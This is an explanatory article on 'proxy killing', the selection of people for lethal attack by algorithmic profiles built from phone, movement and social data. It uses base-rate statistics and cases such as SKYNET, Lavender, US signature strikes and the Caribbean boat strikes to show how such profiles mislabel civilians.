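# Proxy killing and the delegation of lethal decisions to algorithmic profiling

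## What is meant by proxy killing

Proxy killing is the killing of a person because measurable traits, such as whom they call and where they sleep, are treated as proof that they are a lawful target. "Proxy" has its statistical sense here, since the traits stand in for a fact that the attacker cannot observe, usually membership of an armed group. Soldiers have always had to guess at such facts, but large stores of phone records, camera footage and social media data let an army make the same guess about a whole population. The phrase is unrelated to proxy war, in which a state fights through an allied militia or a client government. It is a descriptive label rather than a settled term in the literature on targeting, and no state is known to have declared a doctrine under that name.

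An invented case illustrates proxy killing. A man in his thirties repairs phones in a town that an armed group partly controls. The army fighting that group holds the telephone company's records, which show that he regularly calls four numbers belonging to suspected members, that he has changed his handset or SIM card five times in a year, and that his phone has spent several nights near a building the group uses. Software compares his record with those of men the army already believes to be members and scores him 82 out of 100. Everyone above 80 goes on the list of proposed targets. An officer opens the file, checks that the entries match the software's report, and approves an attack. Nobody has seen the man fight, carry a weapon or take an order. He may be a member who is careful with his phones, or his trade may explain the whole file, since he changes phones because he repairs them and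 half the town, including suspected members, uses his shop.

The software in this case is a classifier, which assigns something to a category based on its measured traits. Here the categories are "member" and "not a member". Many classifiers first compute a score for how closely a record resembles those of known members, then use a threshold to turn the score into a category. The software's makers chose the scale, so a score of 82 does not necessarily mean an 82 per cent chance of membership.

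*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature that the monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, tells a similar fictional story with a scale of one to ten and a threshold of seven. A man called Christo scores seven. About 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and street cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. The analyst has three minutes to review this. Airwars says the technology in the story is real and in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

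### Three conditions

A killing is a proxy killing when it meets three conditions. First, the attacker selects the victim as a person, rather than targeting a vehicle or building he occupies. Second, the attacker selects him because he has traits that are more common among members of the target group than among other people. Third, the attacker's procedure does not require independent evidence about him before the attack.

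The most difficult term is "independent evidence", which means information about something the man himself has done, or about his role, that does not rest on his resemblance to others. A witness who saw him carry ammunition, a captured membership roll or an intercepted order addressed to him would count. Further traits that he merely shares with suspects would not count. For example, if the repairman's calls connect him to four suspects, his social media links to the same four add little confirmation.

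Christo's case is harder to classify. The analyst first noticed him because his SIM card entered an area under watch. Shortly afterwards, the army intercepted a text message from the phone. The machine translation contained the words "launching soon", which triggered an emergency procedure. If a competent translator had confirmed that reading, the army would have had evidence about Christo himself, and his death would be a doubtful example of proxy killing. But the analyst could not read the dialect, the duty translator was unavailable, and the analyst skipped part of the file for lack of time, so the message was treated as just another flag.

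In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study of autonomous weapons and human rights, the lawyer Maya Brehm proposed a requirement that helps with such cases. She held that people must stay involved in algorithmic targeting closely enough to explain the reasoning behind a decision in the concrete circumstances. The officer in the invented case can recite the traits that led the software to flag the repairman, but this does not explain why anyone should think that he fights.

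All targeting relies on signs, and a uniform is a measurable trait, as is a new SIM card. But soldiers wear uniforms to identify themselves as soldiers, and people don't get new SIM cards to identify themselves as anything.

Whether an attack is a proxy killing depends on the grounds for it, not its result. If the repairman turns out to have built bombs in his back room, his death was still a proxy killing, because the army targeted him on the basis of a proxy. The definition also does not settle whether the attack was lawful, which depends on how much certainty the law requires and how much the traits actually provide.

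Software that only finds vehicles or buildings falls outside the definition of proxy killing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli system called Gospel, which processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate buildings, bridges and tunnels. The paper also discusses Lavender, which ranks people, according to accounts Israeli intelligence analysts gave to reporters. A system that locates structures can contribute to many deaths, and raise serious legal questions, without anyone having selected the dead by their traits. However, the boundary is easy to cross. If an army bombs a house because a man with a high profiling score lives there, the man is the target and the attack counts as proxy killing.

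### Distinction and the target profile

Under the rule of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In a war against an armed group, members with a continuous fighting role count as lawful targets. Other people lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

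No sensor detects a "continuous fighting role". Brehm argues in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, that such legal categories are fluid and require judgement in context, so they translate poorly into anything a machine can measure. She writes that even detecting a firearm would not be enough, including when combined with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. Armies therefore turn to proxy variables, such as telephone contacts, which they can measure, in place of membership of an armed group, which they cannot.

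A few months earlier, Brehm's colleague Richard Moyes had analysed the general mechanism in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019). He took the term "target profile", which diplomats and the defence sector already used, and defined it as the set of conditions under which a weapon system applies force. To build a profile, a designer picks characteristics of the intended target that sensors can register and uses them as a proxy for it. The profile then sorts everything into targets and non-targets. His simplest example is the landmine. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles also fit its profile. Moyes sees every profile as an approximation of someone's intention, and argues that a commander who does not know what else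 fits it cannot foresee whom or what the weapon will strike.

A mine does not carry out proxy killing in the sense defined above, because a weight above 10 kilograms is no more common among fighters than among other adults. Moyes's notion also has to be broadened somewhat to cover the phone repairman. He was writing about weapons that fire on a sensor reading without human evaluation, whereas the repairman's profile draws on a year of records and there is an officer between the profile and the missile. The sorting works the same way in both cases and has the same problem, a gap between the people the army means to attack and the people who fit the profile. That gap is especially hard to close when the targets are people because, as Moyes points out, a person can become a combatant and later stop being one, so a marker that was valid last month may not be valid today. He objects to profiling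 people in any case, because it reduces them to data points before they are killed.

### From data to damage assessment

Armed forces organise attacks as a cycle. The details differ between countries' doctrines (their official written guidance), but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published American, NATO and Australian documents into four phases, and the repairman passes through all of them.

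1. Commanders set the aims of the campaign, for instance to break up the armed group's organisation in the town.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Here the army gathers the phone records, the software scores them, and the officer reviews the file. Staff may also estimate how many civilians the attack would harm.
3. A unit carries out the mission. It locates the man, follows him and strikes.
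4. Staff assess the result.

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warn that the phases overlap in practice and sometimes run backwards. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman gives the more detailed sequence that the American military uses for an individual attack: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

The timing of the question "is he a member?" matters for proxy killing. It comes up in the second phase of the cycle, possibly weeks before anyone flies a drone. Blanchard and Bruun report that software already nominates people at this stage by checking whether their daily habits correlate with those of other suspects. Once the strike unit takes over, the remaining question tends to be where he is. Suchman notes that "precision" in military use almost always describes how accurately a weapon reaches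 its aim point. A missile can be precise in this sense, hitting the repairman through the window of his shop, even if he was targeted by mistake.

The assessment in the final phase may not reveal the mistake either. If assessors check only whether the strike killed the man on the list, they will record a success even if he did not belong to the group.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

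Public debate about machines and killing has centred on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Such weapons are older and simpler than the nickname "killer robots" suggests, and many need no artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes mines and the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles. Armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, mostly where no civilians are present and with an operator who can intervene. A military drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot makes all the decisions about whom to attack.

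A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it may describe a situation, forecast what will happen, or recommend a course of action, which includes nominating a target. It can be used in most of the targeting cycle, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack him unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person acts on its output, so that person is in principle a safeguard. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this view in a submission to the United Nations. It accepts that commanders may use such tools, and that well-designed ones may even reduce civilian harm, but holds that the people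 using them must comply with the law because the tools themselves cannot.

Neither category coincides with proxy killing. An anti-ship missile that picks its own target by radar signature is an autonomous weapon and kills sailors, but it needs no profile of people. The repairman dies after an officer approves a decision-support system's recommendation, and his death meets all three conditions because the approval added no evidence about the repairman. An autonomous weapon could also meet them if its makers gave it a profile of people based on, say, gait, gestures and dress. The ICRC considers the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the rule of distinction.

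Changing a setting can also turn one kind of system into the other. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, and in automatic mode the system engages by itself. A list of scored people would change in a similar way if an army connected it directly to a weapon.

It remains unclear whether proxy killing is spreading. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, leaked documents and official denials, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes that public information often does not establish how far humans took part in a given attack. It is also unclear what is new about the practice, since the United States was already carrying out signature strikes (drone attacks on unnamed men whose behaviour fitted a pattern) before the current generation of software existed.

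States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for another two years, still without opening negotiations on binding rules. Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention. The ICRC's position paper calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it does not cover these systems. A treaty on those lines would not stop algorithmic profiling from putting people on target lists.

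## How a statistical profile turns people into targets

Profiling starts with records on a whole population, because software can score only the people an army has data on. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that Israeli targeting tools in Gaza apparently draw on continuous surveillance of all Palestinian residents. Analysts pull from such records the files of people they already regard as members of an armed group, and use them as training examples. There may be only a handful of these files.

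Engineers then turn the records into traits that a computer can compare, such as how many phone masts a handset connected to in a month, or how many suspects its owner called. A learning algorithm compares the training examples with everyone else and gives the most weight to the traits that best separate the two groups. Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, described a "target machine" of this kind in a 2021 book. His examples of traits that could raise suspicion include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. According to *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024), Sariel added that people choose the traits at first, but over time the machine identifies traits on its own.

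As in the phone repairman's case, the software then scores everyone, and those above the officers' threshold go on the list of proposed targets.

### Learning from members alone

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam and messages they have marked as legitimate. An army usually has labelled examples of only one kind. It may hold files on several hundred men it regards as confirmed members, but it has no matching set of confirmed non-members, because never having fought leaves no record. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and members the army has not yet found. Statisticians call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning.

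The simplest approach is to train the software to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones, as if the unlabelled were all civilians. This works under one condition. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, then for a person with traits *x*

P(labelled | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*),

where *c* is the share of all members whom the army has already labelled. Since *c* is the same for everyone, the software ranks people in the right order even though it trained on the wrong question. But to turn a score into a chance of membership, the engineers have to divide by *c*, and for that they need to know how many members exist. Suppose the army has labelled 500. If the group has 20,000 members, *c* is 2.5 per cent, and a man whose score is 2 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of being a member. If the group has 1,000 members, *c* is 50 per cent, and the same score means a 4 per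 cent chance.

The condition probably fails in any case, because armies do not find members at random, but find the ones who are careless with their phones, live near informers, or belong to units that intelligence officers have watched for years. Software trained on these men will find more people like them. It will give a low score to a member who leaves his phone at home and a high score to a civilian who happens to live like the careless members.

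The labels may also be wrong. Engineers call the labels they use to train and test software "ground truth", but here the labels record what an intelligence service believed. Suchman, drawing on the researcher Florian Jaton, argues in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* that an algorithm reproduces its ground truth whenever it processes new data. If analysts labelled men as members mainly because of their clan, the software will pick out more men from that clan. Tests will not expose the mistake if the test labels came from the same analysts. Civilian police forces have a similar problem. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) notes that designers who want to predict reoffending use re-arrest as a proxy, and re-arrest depends partly on whom the police choose to watch.

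Some labels are wrong because nobody has settled what they mean. Kozlovski quotes an Israeli source who wondered whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong but has left, counts as an operative. Whoever labels such men in effect also labels everyone who resembles them. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that training data built on similarly broad definitions could put more civilians at risk. It does not claim to know which definitions the military's engineers used.

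### What a flag is worth

Even with perfect labels, a low error rate can produce a list with many errors. Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Its software finds 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The list holds 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so only 62 per cent of the people on it are fighters.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for a single flagged person:

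P(fighter | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.016 ÷ 0.0258 ≈ 0.62

The 0.02 is the base rate, the share of the screened population that belongs to the target group, so before the screening, the odds that a randomly chosen adult is a fighter are 1 to 49. Fighters are 80 times as likely as civilians to receive a flag, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80 and makes them 80 to 49.

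If only 1,000 of the million adults are fighters, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same flag raises them only to 80 to 999. The software is unchanged, but the list now holds 800 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so only about 7 per cent of the people on it are fighters. An army that tests a system in an area full of fighters and then runs it across a quiet province could fail to notice that most of the people it flags are civilians.

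The literature review *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* concludes that algorithms do not work for detecting terrorism. A ratio that high can arise only where terrorists are extremely rare, as they are in a country at peace. It is a poor guide to a war zone where one adult in fifty fights, although the same arithmetic applies there.

The army also has to measure the software's false positive rate, which is hard without confirmed civilians. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, and engineers draw 100,000 unlabelled people at random from the population with 20,000 fighters. About 2,000 of them are fighters whom the army has not identified, and the software flags 1,600 of these along with 980 civilians. An engineer who assumes that all the unlabelled people are civilians will report a false positive rate of about 2.6 per cent, which is too high. Another engineer may assume that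 all 2,580 flagged people are newly discovered fighters. The data alone cannot show how many of them are fighters, so somebody would have to investigate a sample by other means, which is the kind of work that the software was supposed to save.

Anonymous insiders reported that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, in an account that Kozlovski relays and the Israeli military disputes. That figure refers to the share of people correctly flagged, so even if true, it would hold only for the population and threshold used to measure it.

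### Lowering the threshold

Commanders who want more names can lower the threshold. Suppose this finds 90 per cent of the 20,000 fighters but raises the false positive rate to 3 per cent. The list grows to 18,000 fighters and 29,400 civilians, and the share of fighters on it drops from 62 to 38 per cent.

The 38 per cent figure averages the new names with the old ones, which hides how inaccurate the new ones are. Lowering the threshold added 2,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so only 9 per cent of the added names are fighters. The fighters who stood out most were already on the list. Those just below the old threshold look much more like civilians, and civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1. Between the two thresholds lie 10 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians, so a score in that range multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by only 5, compared with 80 for a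 flag at the original threshold.

Officers have to choose the threshold because the software cannot. An article in the European Institute of the Mediterranean's 2025 yearbook (IEMed, 2025) argues that an army's operating procedures ultimately determine the effect of its AI systems, and gives the threshold for identifying a target as an example. An army can also set the threshold without meaning to. If a commander demands a fixed number of new targets each day, staff will work down the ranking until they have enough, and the new targets will have lower scores as the highest scorers die or go into hiding. Sariel's book suggests that this pressure is real. In the passages that Kozlovski relays, Sariel complained that people could not produce enough targets per day and called them a "bottleneck".

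### SKYNET

Armies rarely publish the error rates of such systems, and the best-documented example comes from a leak. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. They scanned metadata (records of when, where and with whom a phone connects, without the content of the calls) from about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The analysts were looking for strangers who used their phones in similar ways to known couriers, and deliberately did not trace calls outwards from those couriers.

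They compared the phones on 80 traits and reported, for example, that couriers travelled more than typical phone users in Pakistan. Another set of slides, also published by The Intercept as *SKYNET*, lists behaviours that the wider programme looked for, including repeatedly visiting places of interest, frequently switching the phone off, excessively swapping SIM cards or handsets, and only receiving calls.

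The analysts had seven known courier phones. They trained the software on six, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each phone in turn. For comparison, they picked random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. Their simplest method, which measured how similar each phone was to the average courier phone, flagged 20 per cent of the random phones at the threshold where it found half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 per cent. Adding more training examples lowered it to 0.008 per cent, according to the results table in the ACLU's copy of *SKYNET*.

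Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 per cent about 4,400. The analysts did not estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the version with the lower rate would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about one flag in ten would be correct.

Both error rates are also less certain than they look, because they rest on small counts. A rate of 0.008 per cent means that the software wrongly flagged about eight of the 100,000 random phones in the test, and "half the couriers" means half of seven. The simplest method also did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, which are presumably harder to tell apart from couriers' phones than a random foreign traveller's.

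The extra training examples raise the problem of labels again. The analysts collected them by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers whose travel patterns looked "interesting". The software also measured travel, so the analysts were partly choosing examples that already fitted the profile. As a further check, they counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning that intelligence agencies had already selected them for surveillance. They found 21, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and concluded that they were on the right track. This is some evidence that the software had picked up more than noise. But it shows only agreement with earlier suspicion, which may have rested on the same travel patterns, and it doesn't explain why the other 479 phones scored so highly.

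One slide names the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, probably Ahmed Zaidan, and records that he worked for Al Jazeera. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* recounts that Zaidan ran the broadcaster's Pakistan bureau and had interviewed Osama bin Laden twice before September 2001. His work required him to travel to meet militants. A courier would make much the same journeys, and the metadata did not show their purpose.

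In a 2016 dispute over the slides, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, warned that the NSA's assessment of its software would be "ridiculously optimistic" if it had tested the software on the records used to train it. The analysts partly avoided this problem by holding each courier out of the training data in turn, but seven couriers is still a small sample. *Death by Data* also cites a calculation that the lower error rate would misclassify 15,000 people. That calculation applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the analysts scanned 55 million phones.

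The larger dispute is over whether anyone died because of SKYNET. Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether and how its output had informed targeting. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used such tools as one source among several. Critics cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata. But he was not describing SKYNET, and metadata can also help to locate a man whom other evidence has already identified. SKYNET's analysts called their results preliminary. How the output is used matters more than its error rate, because an agency might tolerate 4,400 wrong leads when deciding whose phone to monitor, but the same errors would be catastrophic on a strike list.

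### What Unit 8200 disclosed

The clearest official account of finding militants this way comes from an Israeli officer identified as Colonel Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre. At a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023, he said the unit had a system that located "dangerous people" from a list of previously incriminated people, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The system took seconds to do work that had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. He also said the unit's AI tools had helped create a bank of 200 new targets during the 2021 operation in Gaza.

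Ynetnews reported the talk differently, saying that the system picked out the leaders of Hamas rocket units from "a large pool of known militants", and that Israeli forces killed them. The difference affects the base rate. When the software searches only known militants, nearly everyone it flags will at least be a militant, and it only has to identify the leaders. But if it starts from a list of known militants and searches the general population, most of the people it scores are civilians.

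Human Rights Watch supports the wider reading. It reports that the officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, and that the tool relied on positive-unlabelled learning. It believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. It also says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That phrase is too strong for the mathematics, which can rank people usefully, but it fits any case where nobody checks a flag before treating it as fact.

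Neither news report gives an error rate, and the figure of 200 new targets measures only output. Even if all 200 names were right, that would be little evidence that a much longer list was accurate. Anonymous sources later told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and a list that long has to include people ranked much lower. According to Israel Defense, the unit also updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation. Updates can correct mistakes, but each one can also change who scores above the threshold, so an error rate measured before an update may not apply after it.

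### Errors that a test set does not show

Engineers measure error rates on a test set, a group of labelled records kept out of training. A test set can reveal only mistakes that its labels expose, and the labels can look correct despite several kinds of targeting mistake.

A profile may label a phone rather than the person a missile would hit. SKYNET's analysts scored phones, and their test counted a success whenever the software found a courier's phone, regardless of who was carrying it. Families share phones, and people lend or sell them, so months of suspicious history may come from someone other than the current user. Human Rights Watch considers a mobile phone an unreliable proxy for a human target, particularly in a war, when people often change numbers and devices. An American drone operator quoted in *Death by Data* described strikes aimed at phones in the hope that the right person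 was holding them.

Other mistakes affect small groups whose daily lives resemble the profile. Where an armed group governs a territory, a policeman may report to its officials, and an aid worker may have to call them to get a convoy through. A member's brother may call him every day and sleep in the same house. Such people can all have high scores with little effect on the overall false positive rate. Suppose that 500 of the 980,000 civilians in the worked example are aid workers and the software flags every one of them. They add only 0.05 percentage points to the rate. To see the problem, an engineer would have to identify the aid workers and test the software on them separately.

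Opposing militants can even bring a person into contact with them. In August 2012 an American drone killed a Yemeni imam named Salem, his relative Waleed, who was a policeman, and three young men who had come demanding to see the imam. Salem had preached against al-Qaeda days earlier. The United States has not explained how it chose the target, so the case does not prove a profiling error. But a record of the meeting would have looked the same whether or not Salem was conspiring with the three men.

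War also changes ordinary behaviour. People who flee their homes change address, sometimes repeatedly, and people who lose a phone in the rubble get another. After Israel cut the power lines to Gaza and the territory's only power station ran out of fuel, many residents could not keep their phones charged. Sariel's book treated changes of phone and address as possible grounds for suspicion, and the NSA's list included frequently powering down a phone. A test set from before the bombing would not show how many civilians had since acquired these traits. If this change raised the false positive rate in the worked example from 1 to 3 per cent, while the software still found 80 per cent of the fighters, the share of flagged people who were fighters would fall from 62 to 35 per cent.

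Investigations after strikes could expose many of these errors, but only if someone finds out who the dead were. Just Security refers to records in which American officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". The Obama administration estimated that almost eight years of strikes had killed between 64 and 117 non-combatants, while independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801. The journalist Azmat Khan and her team examined more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State. Khan found that the military repeatedly failed to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground, as Suchman recounts in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*. These strikes did not necessarily involve profiling software, but an army that repeated these failures would have no reliable way to correct such software.

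The damage is worse if the army presumes that the dead were fighters. Suppose it kills everyone on the first list in the worked example and records each as a confirmed member. Its files will show 25,800 correct flags and no errors. If engineers retrain the software on those files, its examples of fighters will include 9,800 civilians. If the phone repairman is one of them, his customers will have a dead "member" among their contacts, and their scores will rise.

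## How profiling differs from older ways of choosing whom to attack

Armies have mostly chosen people to attack on one of four grounds: they belong to an enemy force, someone has seen them do something hostile, an intelligence file names them, or their behaviour fits a pattern.

In a war between states, the simplest ground for attacking someone is membership of the enemy's armed forces. A gunner who sees a column of enemy infantry does not need to know anything about the individuals in it, because their uniforms show that they are soldiers. Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, so their opponents look for other evidence of membership, such as a captured membership roll, a payroll or a prisoner's admission. This evidence may be out of date, but another officer can read it and look for the same name elsewhere.

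When a person is targeted for hostile conduct, the evidence is the act itself. A sentry who sees a man fire a rocket can shoot back without knowing his name. The sentry may be mistaken, since a tripod looks a lot like a launcher at 600 metres, but film of the scene or the object the man was holding can settle the question afterwards.

In American usage, a "personality strike" is an attack on a named person on whom there is an intelligence file. Analysts usually begin with a lead, such as an informant's tip, and then look for more evidence about the same person. The file can still be wrong. Informants may lie to settle scores, and a leaked American military document from 2013, which E-International Relations cites, warned that foreign governments with their own agendas often supplied the intercepted communications. But a sceptical colleague can try to disprove the claims in a file, such as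 "he met the bomb-maker on 3 May".

In a signature strike, the attackers might see unidentified armed men loading a truck at night outside a suspected militant compound, and infer from the pattern that the men are militants.

| Ground for attack | What is observed | Who draws the inference | Can the reason be stated? | How many people can be processed | How an error could be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
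| Uniform or membership | Dress, insignia, captured rolls | Soldier or commander | Yes | Whole units at once | Prisoners, bodies and enemy records show who belonged |
| Hostile conduct | An act, such as firing a weapon | Whoever sees it | Yes | The people in view | Film, witnesses or recovered objects contradict the report |
| Named person with a file | Informants' reports, intercepts and papers about him | Analysts, often over months | Yes, though it is often secret | As many as analysts have time to investigate | A colleague disproves an entry, or a source retracts it |
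| Pattern of behaviour | Conduct of unnamed people, seen from a drone or in phone data | Analysts and operators | Usually, though the pattern may be vague | Everyone under watch in an area | Someone identifies the dead |
| Algorithmic profile | Records of calls, movements and associations | Software, using weights it learned from examples | The inputs can be listed, but often not why they add up to membership | Millions | Someone investigates a sample of flagged people by other means |

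A profile that includes a person's name is still not equivalent to an intelligence file. In the phone repairman's case, the army knows his name and every number he has called in the past year, but nobody has seen him do anything hostile. A drone crew watching masked men fire mortars knows far less about them but has much better grounds for thinking they are fighters.

### Phoenix and the first signature strikes

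The Phoenix programme, which the CIA helped set up in South Vietnam in 1967, used intelligence files on a large scale. It aimed to "neutralise" members of the Viet Cong's secret civilian administration, which meant capturing them, persuading them to defect or killing them. Local offices compiled files from informants and interrogations, American advisers kept computerised records of suspects, and officials set monthly quotas. William Colby, who had overseen the American side of the programme, told Congress in 1971 that 20,587 people had been killed under it, and maintained that most had died in ordinary military operations.

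People supplied the names that the computers stored and counted. But a quota can lower the standard people apply, just as it can lower a software threshold. Staff could also meet the quota on paper by recording someone who had died in a firefight as a member of the secret administration.

American signature strikes began in Pakistan in 2008, under George W. Bush, and Barack Obama later authorised them in Yemen too. Some officials thought the patterns used to choose targets were far too loose. One told the New York Times about a joke that when the CIA sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thinks it has found a terrorist training camp.

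Jo Becker and Scott Shane, who reported that remark in 2012, also wrote, citing several officials, that the administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, a 25-year-old farmer killed beside a militant would count as a combatant until he was cleared. In 2016 the administration denied that it considered every military-age man near a target a combatant.

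The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's monitoring suggests that as many as a quarter of the people killed in Obama's drone strikes may have been civilians. Experts cited by E-International Relations think signature strikes probably caused the vast majority of these deaths, but this is a judgement rather than a count, because the government rarely disclosed which kind of strike it had carried out. Obama signalled in 2013 that he would phase out signature strikes, and Donald Trump reportedly brought them back within months of taking office in 2017.

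E-International Relations argues that the "signature" in these strikes came much more from phone and travel data than from watching people. If so, signature strikes were already close to algorithmic profiling, since SKYNET used the same sorts of data to search for couriers. The remaining difference is whether a person chose the pattern and could describe it, or a learning algorithm derived it from examples.

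### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America. A strike on 30 November 2026 brought the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The campaign is a useful test because it involves killing people by category, and no official has said that an algorithm chose them.

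Before the boat strikes began, US authorities treated drug smugglers as criminal suspects with a right to due process. Bertrand (2026) reports in *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* that a classified legal opinion now justifies killing them by reference to a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. According to CBS News' *U.S. forces strike alleged drug boat in Pacific, second since Maduro's capture*, the administration has told Congress that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the boats' crews are "unlawful combatants".

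The signs the military makes public mostly concern the boats. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Completes 66th Lethal Strike on a Suspected Smuggling Boat* (2026) describes one that the military destroyed in June 2026. It was travelling at high speed on a known smuggling route, with four outboard motors and a heavy load of packages towards the bow. Together these signs are reasonable evidence of smuggling, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular man on board belongs to a cartel, works for one for a day's pay, or is a passenger.

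Officials have contradicted one another about how much they know about the people aboard the targeted boats. In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are". The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) cited seven unnamed government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing.

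Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, described one such briefing on the record. Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro (2025), in *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes*, quote her as saying that Pentagon officials "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessel". She said the officials needed only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation, which could be "as much as three hops away from a known member".

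Her account does not define a hop. In phone-record analysis, a hop is usually one link between two people who have been in contact, so a person three hops away is a contact of a contact of a contact. If everyone has 50 contacts and none overlap, more than 120,000 people are within three hops of a single member. Real contacts overlap heavily, so the number is smaller, but in a fishing port where everyone knows everyone, three hops could still include most of the town.

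The accounts of the first strike, which killed 11 people on 2 September 2025, are particularly hard to reconcile. The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*, relaying NBC News, reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that all 11 were on a list of approved targets and that intelligence officials had confirmed their identities. But *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff told a closed briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking. Almost all the other strikes killed between one and four people. A government source told Turse that such a large crew would be a high risk for a cartel moving drugs, so the number of people aboard was a reason to doubt that this was a drug run.

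If Jacobs's account is accurate, the strikes her briefers described are proxy killings, because a distant connection to the cartel would be enough to select a man as a target, without evidence of what he did for it. Three officials told Turse that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order directed forces to attack suspected smuggling boats and kill their crews, so the people were targets as well as the boats. If Bradley's account is accurate, the first attack was more like a strike on named people, although how their names got onto the list would still matter.

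Southern Command, which runs the campaign, says that intelligence confirmed the boats' involvement in trafficking. That intelligence could include an informant who watched the crew load cocaine, which would be independent evidence that they were smugglers. But the administration claims that they are combatants. Soon after the campaign became controversial, Just Security drew up questions for Congress to ask the administration, including what makes someone a "member" of a listed group and whether communicating with members about selling their drugs would be enough. WOLA, a Latin America research and advocacy organisation, found in July 2026 that nearly everything about the operation remained secret apart from videos and general information about each attack.

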